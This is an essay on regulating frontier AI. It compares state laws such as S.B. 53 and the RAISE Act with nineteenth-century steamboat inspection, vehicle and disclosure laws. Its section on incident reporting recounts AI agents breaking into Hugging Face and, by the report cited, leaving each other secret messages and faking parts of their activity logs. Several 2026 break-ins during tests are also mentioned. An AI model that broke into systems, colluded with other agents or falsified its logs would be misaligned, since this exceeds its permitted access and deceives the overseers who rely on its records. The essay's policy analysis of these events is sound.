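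Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument about slow adoption is much stronger for jobs than for attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Slow adoption also offered no protection against several of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests, before any customer had decided whether to trust the model. The asteroid comparison may also overstate how much time is available. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path, but nobody knows whether research on misalignment will finish before the models it concerns are in use. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the argument also doesn't apply to laws about harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

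A third position is to prepare early but leave the detailed rules until later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) starts from the premise that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that what it will be able to do is highly uncertain. It argues that governments should begin preparing now, because hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. The preparations it proposes are reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, audits, and rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

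Winter and Bullock argue that most of this would cost developers very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. They think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a small chance of improving a change as big as the Industrial Revolution is worth a great deal. But they oppose detailed rules written in advance, which can go out of date almost at once. In 1992, for example, Congress regulated home taping of music just before personal computers made the law mostly irrelevant.

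The steamboat record strongly supports half of this. After the *Aetna*, the House concluded that it "was not prepared in its present state of information" to legislate, as Frazier recounts. It then did nothing to get that information for six years. But information alone was not enough, since Congress did not act on most of the Institute's advice for another fifteen years. An agency with the power to set boiler standards could have acted in 1837 without waiting for another vote. Winter and Bullock's case for flexible legal powers is therefore more important than their case for reports. It is also more controversial, because the burden on companies stays small only until someone uses those powers.

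The three camps agree about more than one might expect. Frazier wants governments to invest in finding out about harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor favor transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They mostly disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a company before anyone has been hurt. Frazier's answer seems reasonable for harms that are repeated and survivable, provided the law forces a review. But officials need the power to stop a company in advance when the harm would be irreversible, because it would then be too late to learn from the disaster and improve the rule.

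Two writers who usually disagree about AI regulation propose, in an article on LawAI's site, that a rule should take effect automatically, but only once AI can check compliance cheaply. In their example, a rule on exports of risky models, the checking system must have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each and cost no more than $10,000 per model. The condition protects small firms from legal bills, and it should work fairly well if dangerous abilities and automated checking improve together. If the dangerous abilities come first, the rule will arrive late. The writers also concede that a hostile official could decline to announce that the condition had been met.

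Governments can always repeal a bad rule, but in one famous case repeal took 31 years. The option of repeal therefore doesn't by itself justify restricting first whenever the harm might be irreversible.

### A traction-engine rule for motor cars

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to work any self-propelled vehicle on a public road. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag to warn people riding or driving horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

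Britain's 1865 restrictions on road vehicles were more reasonable than they now sound. Parliament was worried about steam traction engines, some of which weighed twelve to fourteen tons. One member described machines nine feet wide on roads only twelve feet wide, and the Home Secretary, George Grey, said there had already been fatal accidents. Railway companies and the owners of horse-drawn carriages had also lobbied for restrictions. But a member named Ayrton thought ten miles an hour might suit London better than two, because a slow engine would obstruct traffic for longer.

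Most of the later trouble came from the definition. The Act covered every locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", whatever it weighed. When Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built petrol vehicles in Germany in the mid-1880s, British law treated a one-ton car the same as a fourteen-ton engine. Parliament had relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front. Vehicles under three tons did not get a separate class until 1896, when a new Act let them travel at up to fourteen miles an hour.

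The Act probably slowed the start of Britain's car industry, but the common claim that it cost Britain the industry doesn't fit the dates very well. Petrol cars hardly existed before 1886, so the Act held them back for only about ten of its thirty or so years. The United States had no such national law, yet it too trailed France, the world leader in the 1890s. By 1913 British factories were making more motor vehicles than German ones, and in the 1930s Britain overtook France as Europe's largest producer. The Act may have done more damage to steam-powered road vehicles, which existed the whole time it was in force.

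### S.B. 1047 and the falling price of computing

California's legislature tried to avoid this kind of mistake by setting numerical thresholds. Its bill S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. It covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost threshold was probably meant to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them.

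The two thresholds coincide only when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If a dollar buys fewer, any model that passes the operations test also passes the cost test. If it buys more, a developer can train a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the bill does not cover that model.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, projected that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million that year to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate, the cost would fall about 28 percent a year and would have dropped below $100 million during 2025. The next table shows the result.

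| Year | Price of 10^26 operations | Smallest training run covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10^26 operations |
| 2025 | $112 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $43 million | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |

By 2029 a developer could therefore have trained a model using three times as many operations as the original threshold without coming under the law. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so it could have exempted more models but could not have brought the cheaper ones back under the law.

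Better training methods cause a separate problem by letting a developer get the same abilities from fewer operations. Winter and Bullock point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, released in January 2025. They say this would have made the cost threshold more or less obsolete within months. But by one estimate R1 took only about 3 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent of the other threshold, so the bill would not have covered it even without the cost test. An earlier draft also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as the big ones. That clause might have covered R1, but the legislature removed it after pressure from the industry.

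As vehicles got lighter, the Locomotive Act applied to more and more vehicles that its drafters had never imagined. S.B. 1047 would have had the opposite problem, covering fewer of the models that had worried California legislators over time. In both cases, only the legislature could have updated the relevant number or definition. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers and update the definition regularly. They accept that this gives a lot of power to unelected officials, but think legislators can limit it by keeping the delegated authority narrow and overseeing the agency.

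Even a well-chosen threshold can apply at the wrong time. Many proposals apply when a model is released, but Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use their models internally. A barrier to release would also extend the period when only the developer has access to a model. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the tests that went wrong in 2026.

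### What open weights do to a rule for makers

S.B. 1047, like most proposals about frontier models, put its duties on the developer. This is sensible while the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can watch how people use it, correct faults and turn it off. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to other people's copies. Nobody can recall the weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas the buyer of a faulty boiler could return it.

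Duties that a developer can finish before release, such as testing and reporting, still work for an open model. But the results become less reliable after release, because others can train the model further and remove its safeguards. It is then unclear who counts as the model's maker. According to Winter and Bullock, the European Union's AI Act already has this problem, because it attaches duties to models without always making clear when a modified model is a new one.

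The law could instead put duties on whoever modifies a model, hosts it or uses it for something risky. The steamboat Acts similarly put most of their duties on the owners and crews who ran the boats, not on the people who built the boilers. Some critics of rules for models prefer this approach for AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports their view that constraining a model can block useful applications while doing little to prevent harm. This approach would work well enough for hospitals, banks and cloud companies. It would be harder to enforce against a criminal with a copy of the weights, who can run the model in private, whereas steamboats had to tie up at public wharves.

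Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from this that restricting the best models achieves little, because by their estimate the open models available to the public are at most a few months behind. They also think hostile governments can match the best models within months, because the core techniques for building AI are well known.

However, a few months may be more useful than they sound. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous capability, a regulator who hears about it at once can use those months to warn hospitals and power companies before anyone can download a model with the same capability. Congress passed a law only 33 days after the *Henry Clay* fire, but it had already had the Franklin Institute's draft for fifteen years.

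## Lawsuits and disclosure as the first remedies

Legislatures often choose lawsuits or disclosure when they first act against a new danger, because both leave people free to make and sell what they like. These remedies are also cheap, and they don't require anyone in government to know how to build a safe boiler or design a fair loan. In the 1830s, most opponents of steamboat regulation were Democrats, who thought it violated property rights. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Democrats tended to favor remedies that applied after an accident and needed no new officials.

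People who prefer disclosure for AI usually point to how fast the technology changes. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Whether it is a good starting point depends a lot on what happens next. Congress took 14 years to replace its first steamboat law.

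### Suing over boiler explosions

A passenger who sued over an accident normally had to prove that someone had been negligent. That was hard after a boiler explosion, because the boiler was in pieces and the people who had tended it were often dead or still working for the owner. So in 1838 Congress passed an Act that made an explosion prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning that a court would assume negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. Under the same Act, crew members whose carelessness killed someone could be charged with manslaughter and imprisoned for up to ten years.

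The presumption of negligence could work well. In 1851 a boiler flue burst on the *New World*, which was apparently racing another steamboat from Sacramento to San Francisco, and scalded a passenger named Frederick King. The owners had to show that the crew had been careful, so King didn't have to find out what had gone wrong in the engine room. The owners couldn't, and the Supreme Court upheld King's damages even though he had been travelling free.

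But few victims sued. *Bursting Boilers*, by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, gives several reasons, including attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and the fact that steamboat owners were typically too poor to pay the damages a court could award. Hardly any steamboats belonged to limited companies before about 1860, so the owners, usually a few partners, were personally liable for all damages. This was little use to victims if the partners' main asset was the boat that had exploded. English common law, which many American courts followed, also didn't let a family sue over a relative's death, so an owner could owe more for injuring a passenger than for killing one. Britain changed that rule in 1846 and New York in 1847.

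Steamboat explosions on the western rivers fell from about 0.023 per million person-miles in the six years up to 1838 to about 0.010 in the next six. But the rate had already been falling, and once the economists allowed for that trend, they found no significant effect of the 1838 Act. With only 36 yearly figures, they could have missed a small effect, and they couldn't separate the effect of the liability rules from that of the weak inspections in the same law. They did find a large effect of the 1852 Act in the same data, though.

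Steamboat owners persuaded Congress to drop the presumption in 1852, so they must have thought it could cost them money, despite the lack of suits. The threat of prison for crews lasted much longer. Federal prosecutors used its modern version to convict the captain of the *Conception*, a diving boat that burned off California in 2019, killing 34 people. Unlike damages, prison can deter people who have no money. But in 1838 Congress threatened the people working on board with prison, not an owner who had saved money on the boiler.

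### What a court could collect from an AI company

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. An attorney general, a state's chief lawyer, can sue without being a victim and can combine thousands of harms that would each be too small for a private lawsuit. This removes one of the obstacles to lawsuits in the 1830s.

The eight states filed separately in their own courts, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about the safety of ChatGPT. They are also suing for public nuisance, an old legal claim against anyone who endangers a whole community's health or comfort. The states say ChatGPT has reinforced users' delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT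 and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued to hold OpenAI responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

One of the October demands goes far beyond compensation. The states want judges to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. To enforce this, a court would have to predict the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet, and there is no accepted test for that. The result would be a kind of pre-market approval, run by state judges who might disagree with one another.

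Unlike a steamboat partnership, OpenAI has enough money to pay large damages. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims over teenagers' addiction to social media, which shows that the largest technology firms can pay for a great deal of harm. They could even pay for some events that meet the legal threshold for a catastrophe in California and New York, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. But no firm could pay for an engineered pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, nearly 900 times Meta's settlement.

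A developer can't lose more than it is worth, which weakens its incentive to be careful long before any disaster. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. On average the precaution would prevent $10 billion of harm a year, but it would save shareholders only $100 million a year, because they can lose at most $100 billion. If it costs $1 billion a year, a developer that cares only about money will refuse it, even though it would prevent ten times that much harm. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the size of the policy.

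For smaller accidents, the 1838 presumption of negligence may be worth reviving. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, most of the evidence about why it did so is in the developer's logs. A legislature could have courts presume negligence unless the developer produced records showing that it had taken care. This would also give developers a reason to keep good records. The presumption would still be useless against a developer with no money or an anonymous person who has altered an open-weight model.

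### Medicine labels

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell almost any medicine if the label was accurate. The label had to state how much alcohol, opium, cocaine or any of several other drugs the medicine contained. Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, a popular product that parents gave to teething babies, contained morphine. The law did not take it off the market, but its maker had to list the morphine on the label.

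Congress had also banned any label that was "false or misleading in any particular". The government prosecuted O. A. Johnson of Kansas City for selling worthless tablets as a treatment for cancer. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the ban applied to false statements about a medicine's contents, not to false claims about what it would cure. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, thought Congress was more likely to have meant to regulate plain matters of fact than to settle questions on which medical opinion was sharply divided.

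Congress banned false claims of cure the following year, but only if the seller intended to defraud. Sellers could escape by saying they believed in their remedies, unless prosecutors proved otherwise. Congress dropped the need to prove intent in 1938, but the government still had to show that a remedy was worthless. Makers of new drugs did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962.

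### The annual percentage rate

Borrowers before 1968 often had a different problem. A lender's quoted interest rate could be accurate and still tell them very little, because lenders calculated rates in different ways. For example, here are three one-year loans with twelve equal monthly payments, each of which a lender could describe as costing 10 percent:

| How the lender applies 10 percent | Cash received | Monthly payment | Interest paid | Annual percentage rate |
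|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the debt still outstanding each month | $1,000 | $87.92 | $55 | 10.0% |
| To the original loan ("add-on") | $1,000 | $91.67 | $100 | 18.0% |
| To the original loan, deducted in advance ("discount") | $900 | $83.33 | $100 | 19.9% |

On a one-year loan of $1,000 at 10 percent add-on interest, the lender adds $100 to the debt and divides the $1,100 into twelve monthly payments. But the borrower has the full $1,000 only for the first month. The average debt over the year is about $556, so the $100 amounts to an annual rate of about 18 percent.

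More exactly, the annual percentage rate is twelve times the monthly rate *r* that makes the payments worth the same as the cash received:

1,000 = 91.67/(1 + *r*) + 91.67/(1 + *r*)² + … + 91.67/(1 + *r*)¹²

The solution is just under 1.5 percent a month, or about 18 percent a year. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 made lenders calculate the rate in a standard way and show it to borrowers, but it did not limit the rate. Even so, Congress took eight years to pass the law after Senator Paul Douglas, an economist, introduced the first version in 1960.

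### Fee limits against a repayment notice

In 2009 Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act with the CARD Act, which restricted some credit card fees and required a new disclosure. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, measured the effects of both using monthly records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which the same banks issued in much the same way. They subtracted the change on small-business cards from the change on consumer cards to remove the effects of the recession and recovery that both groups shared. This works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, as they had before it.

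The fee rules had a large effect. Banks could no longer charge over-limit fees unless customers had agreed to them in advance, and most late fees could not exceed $25. Customers with low credit scores (below 660) had been paying 14.7 percent of their average balance in fees each year, and the law cut this by about 5.3 percentage points. Across all customers, the law saved 1.6 percent of balances, or about $11.9 billion a year nationwide.

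Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of higher interest rates or less lending, although critics had predicted that banks would raise other charges. Their figures can't rule out, however, that banks recovered as much as 61 percent of the lost fees through interest. The researchers suggest that limits on fees can save customers money when competition is imperfect and customers give the fees little attention.

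The disclosure rule required banks to print on each monthly statement how long the debt would last if the customer made only the minimum payments, and what payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose from 5.3 to 5.7 percent. Even assuming, generously, that these customers would otherwise have paid nothing that month, the notice saved at most $57 million a year, about one two-hundredth of what the fee rules saved.

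That ratio slightly understates the effect of disclosure. Many customers who paid online probably never opened the statement, and the effect was nearly twice as large among accounts owing more than $1,000. The fee rules were also milder than they sound. Most of the saving for customers with low scores came from over-limit fees, which Congress had not banned but only required banks to ask customers about first. Those fees almost disappeared, though banks still let many customers exceed their limits.

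Some disclosures have worked much better. In 2011, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse published an experiment with a chain of payday lenders, which make small loans until the borrower's next payday. The chain gave some customers their cash in an envelope that showed in dollars how the fees would add up if they kept renewing the loan for three months. These customers borrowed about 11 percent less over the next four months than customers who got a plain envelope. The information probably helped because it was in dollars and came as they were taking the money.

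Disclosure can also change what companies sell, even if few customers read it. From 2006, American food makers had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, on nutrition labels, and many changed their recipes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that trans fat in the blood of white adults fell by 58 percent between 2000 and 2009. Labelling doesn't explain the whole decline, because some cities were also banning trans fat in restaurants.

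In both cases, the people at risk could read the disclosure themselves and respond by borrowing less or buying different biscuits. But someone who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used the AI model that helped to start it. Disclosure about such risks therefore has to work mainly through other people, such as officials, journalists and the developer's own staff.

### What California and New York make developers reveal

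After Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, the main state bills on frontier AI moved towards transparency and away from liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. California passed S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The bill lost some safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), but victims can still sue under older laws.

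Some of the disclosures that S.B. 53 requires are public (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, when they apply safeguards and how they protect their model weights. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

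The same developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services two kinds of report that the public can't obtain through a public records request. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. New York assigned oversight to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services. Perhaps the most important difference between the two laws is that New York's officials can write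 further rules, whereas California relies on its legislature to update the definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

| | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
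| Can officials write further rules? | Hardly any | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

These penalties are small. For any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales. S.B. 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum would have been more than $10 million for any model above the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

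S.B. 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each large developer must write its own framework and follow it, so a developer that promises less has fewer obligations. Each company also chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, which makes safety frameworks similar to loan quotes before 1968. Congress fixed the problem for loans with a formula, but there is no agreed formula for catastrophic risk.

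S.B. 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. This ban is stronger than the 1912 rule on medicines because a sincere but unreasonable belief is no defense. But to show that a belief was unreasonable, the state will often need to know what the company's own tests found.

### Who reads the reports and who can act on them

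In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project compared OpenAI's published framework with the release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the group's allegation that the model had reached OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required at that level. OpenAI disputes this. The group couldn't have made the comparison if the framework hadn't been public, but only the Attorney General can take the company to court under S.B. 53.

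The confidential reporting rules may not have required OpenAI to report that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover four kinds of critical incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet each condition of the fourth kind but doubted that it clearly met them all. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

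Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds very much like deception, although the state would still have to show a greater risk of catastrophe. The public learned about it because OpenAI chose to give investigators limited access. They could study only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Arnold and Llerena point out that a reporting duty should produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require proof of deception before anyone has to report.

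California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but S.B. 53 gives it no power to make a developer change anything. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports stay in an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. New York is better placed. DIGIT will work with a research centre at Binghamton University to review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In November, the state's Attorney General also announced a special unit to enforce AI laws.

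Defenders of S.B. 53 see it as a way to collect evidence for later laws. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it relies on the law collecting that evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the argument and accepts that California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

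The summer's break-ins have at least created pressure to fix this. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed S.B. 1047, asked California in August to strengthen S.B. 53. In November a panel appointed by Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline and mandatory independent audits. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of critical incidents from 1 January 2027. If officials keep reading the definition as they did in August, the first summary will leave out the Hugging Face break-in.

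## Inspection, technical standards and operator licences

Disclosure laws mostly give officials a company's own account of what it is doing, whereas inspectors can check for themselves. Congress set up steamboat inspections in 1838 and again in 1852, with very different results, although the boilers had changed little in between.

### Five dollars an inspection

A steamboat owner who needed a certificate under the Act of 1838 asked a federal district judge to name a competent inspector. The hull had to pass once a year and the boilers every six months, but the Act set no standard for what made a boiler safe. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection, so inspectors known to be strict presumably got less work.

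In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, collected complaints about this system from customs officers and others. As Mashaw recounts, judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they were appointing. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain with a bad boiler could look for an inspector who mainly knew about hulls. Steamboats also passed through many judges' districts, so a captain could choose the most lenient inspector along the route.

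A conscientious inspector could not do much better, because the Act did not require a pressure test. Without one, even a thorough visual inspection was "essentially useless", according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. Federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases under the Act in its first ten years. They won nine convictions, and six of those defendants later had some or all of their penalty cancelled.

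The Act's few technical instructions caused problems. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down, but Burke heard that opening it by hand could set off an explosion. Owners also had to replace the flammable hemp ropes between the wheel and the rudder with iron rods or chains. These made the boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

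### What changed in 1852

The new Act had 43 sections, up from 13 in the old one. Each inspection district now had one local inspector for hulls and another for boilers. The government paid them a fixed salary and kept the owners' fees, so inspectors earned nothing extra by passing a boat. They could board without notice, and they had to swear that everything in the certificate was true. An inspector in one district could not relax a repair order from another, which made it harder for captains to find a more lenient inspector.

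Besides the yearly pressure test, the Act required boilermakers to use iron plate stamped with the manufacturer's mark and the iron's grade. It also required engines to have two safety valves, one of them in a locked case that the crew could not open.

The local inspectors also licensed the people who ran the machinery. Engineers had often served apprenticeships of only three months, and critics accused many of them of drunkenness or neglect. Under the new law, inspectors had to be satisfied each year with an engineer's "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience". In 1856 they licensed nearly 3,000 engineers and more than 2,500 pilots, and inspected 1,122 steamers. Licensed men who knew of a defect had to report it as soon as they could or risk losing their licences, so the inspectors had a source of information on board between visits.

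Licences also gave officials a penalty milder than prison that they were more willing to use. In early 1853 the steamers *Fall City* and *Pittsburgh* collided in fog on the Ohio. The Cincinnati inspectors found that the pilots had tried hard to avoid the collision but had broken a new rule requiring them to sound their bells and whistles at least every two minutes. The inspectors briefly suspended the pilots' licences and warned that they would be less lenient next time. Juries had been reluctant to convict anyone of manslaughter for that kind of mistake.

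Licensing can also help people in a trade keep others out. Mark Twain, a former Mississippi pilot, described how this happened on the river. A new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so once every licensed pilot belonged to the pilots' association, nobody could enter the trade without its approval.

Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones, heard appeals from their decisions and met as a board at least once a year to make rules. They started work in October 1852, two months before the Act took effect. The board soon limited how many passengers a boat could carry and added detail to the rules on boiler pressure. In 1855 it stopped local inspectors from approving inflatable life preservers. Congress could have made any of these rules itself, but every year up to 1860 it ignored the board's proposals for amending the Act. Mashaw thinks the real improvement over the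 1838 law was this permanent staff, which could learn from accidents and change its own rules.

### How the pressure test works

The water-pressure test was fairly safe because the inspector had to force only a little extra water into a full boiler. A typical boiler on the western rivers was 32 feet long and 42 inches across, and held roughly 2,000 gallons. At 165 pounds per square inch, water shrinks by only about one part in 2,000 and the iron stretches slightly, so a few extra gallons were enough to reach the test pressure. If a seam opened, the escape of those few gallons released the pressure.

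In a working boiler the water is far above its normal boiling point. When the shell splits, part of the water flashes into steam, which takes up well over a thousand times as much space. A crack that only leaks water during an inspector's test can therefore destroy a steamboat in use.

A boiler that had just held 165 pounds could legally work at 110, so it could lose up to a third of its strength before its working pressure would burst it. The Franklin Institute's stricter test, at three times the working pressure, would have allowed for a loss of two-thirds.

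Neither ratio allowed for overheating. If the water ran low, the fire could weaken the exposed iron within minutes until it failed at a pressure it had held easily when cold. The test could not show whether an engineer would keep the boiler full, which was a good reason to license engineers. It also could not stop a crew from raising the pressure to win a race, which was the reason for the locked valve.

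### The quarrel over the Evans safety guard

Officials also wanted a low-water alarm that did not depend on the engineer. The Treasury favored the Evans safety guard as insurance against incompetent or careless engineers. The Pittsburgh inventor Cadwallader Evans had perfected this melting-alloy alarm in 1850. According to Bernhardt, the engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and "humbug", and thought the device deprived them of control over their own machinery.

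Some people on the river admired the guard. Thomas Haldeman, the captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans, said he would happily stand over boilers fitted with it and defy anyone to blow them up. But the Franklin Institute had found a weakness in designs that let steam press directly on the alloy, and in 1854 the supervising inspectors banned the approval of boilers with this flaw. The engineers' revolt became public in 1859, and the guard had disappeared by the early 1860s.

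Neither side's account is easy to trust. Evans was selling the guards, and an engineer who let the water run low had good reason to dislike an alarm. But the engineers had to use the guards, and they were right that the guards often didn't work.

The dispute also shows why it matters how officials write a technical standard. A design standard prescribes the equipment, such as a particular alloy, while a performance standard prescribes the result and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. The pressure test was a performance standard, because any boiler that held the pressure could pass. The supervising inspectors generally preferred performance standards, and when they recommended an invention, they said that equally effective alternatives were also acceptable.

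However, a performance standard needs something to measure. Nobody could measure in advance whether an engineer would let a boiler run dry, so legislators were tempted to require a safety device instead. Legislators who cannot measure how safely an AI model will behave may likewise be tempted to require a particular safeguard before anyone knows how well it works.

### The *Sultana* and the Act of 1871

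The *Sultana* passed an inspection at St. Louis on 12 April 1865 and exploded near Memphis fifteen days later. In between, a boiler started to leak. A boilermaker at Vicksburg wanted to make extensive repairs but gave in to pressure from the crew and patched it instead.

The patch was a quarter of an inch thick, while the original plate was more than a third of an inch. Under the formula in the 1852 Act, a boiler 46 inches across, like the *Sultana*'s, with quarter-inch plate could work at 110 × 42 ÷ 46, or about 100 pounds per square inch. The boat's certificate, which described the boiler before it was patched, allowed 145. Historians still argue about whether the patch caused the explosion, since low water and mud in the boilers are also plausible causes.

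The same certificate allowed 376 passengers, but the *Sultana* was carrying more than 2,000. The inspectors could not enforce the limit from St. Louis, and the army officers who loaded the boat at Vicksburg ignored it.

In 1871 Congress put a full-time supervising inspector general in Washington in charge of the steamboat inspection service. The new Act also covered ferries, tugs and freight boats, which the 1852 Act had left under the weak rules of 1838, and it extended licensing to captains and chief mates. Some histories date central authority over steamboats to the 1871 Act, while Mashaw finds that a national board was making rules from 1852. They differ mostly over what counts as central authority, since the board could write one set of rules for the whole country but had no permanent head, and its members spent most of the year in their own regions.

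### Did inspection reduce explosions?

The supervising inspectors thought the 1852 Act had reduced deaths. In 1857 the government reported 1,571 deaths in steamboat accidents in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors. If newspapers had exaggerated as much before 1852, deaths would have fallen from about 790 to 315, still a large improvement.

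Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi did a more careful calculation in *Bursting Boilers*, a 1994 draft that was still unpublished in 2008. They counted explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860, using newspapers, government reports and later directories of ships, and divided by estimates of the distance passengers and crews travelled. Travel grew about 55-fold over the period, to nearly 2.8 billion person-miles a year, while explosions rose from four in 1825 to six in 1860. Explosions per person-mile therefore fell by about 97 percent, with most of the fall before 1852.

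To separate the laws' effects from this trend, the economists fitted the yearly rates with an equation that accounted for the passage of time, the average age of the boats and how crowded they were. The Act of 1838 made no significant difference, but after the Act of 1852 the explosion rate was about 65 percent lower than expected from those factors, and the death rate about 83 percent lower.

They also used the pattern up to 1851 to project what would have happened without the new law:

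| Year | Actual explosions per million person-miles | Projected without the Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.00218 | 0.00950 | 77% lower |
| 1854 | 0.00476 | 0.00812 | 41% |
| 1855 | 0.00289 | 0.00750 | 61% |
| 1856 | 0.00127 | 0.00636 | 80% |
| 1857 | 0.00142 | 0.00573 | 75% |
| 1858 | 0.00180 | 0.00558 | 68% |
| 1859 | 0.00256 | 0.00490 | 48% |
| 1860 | 0.00216 | 0.00373 | 42% |

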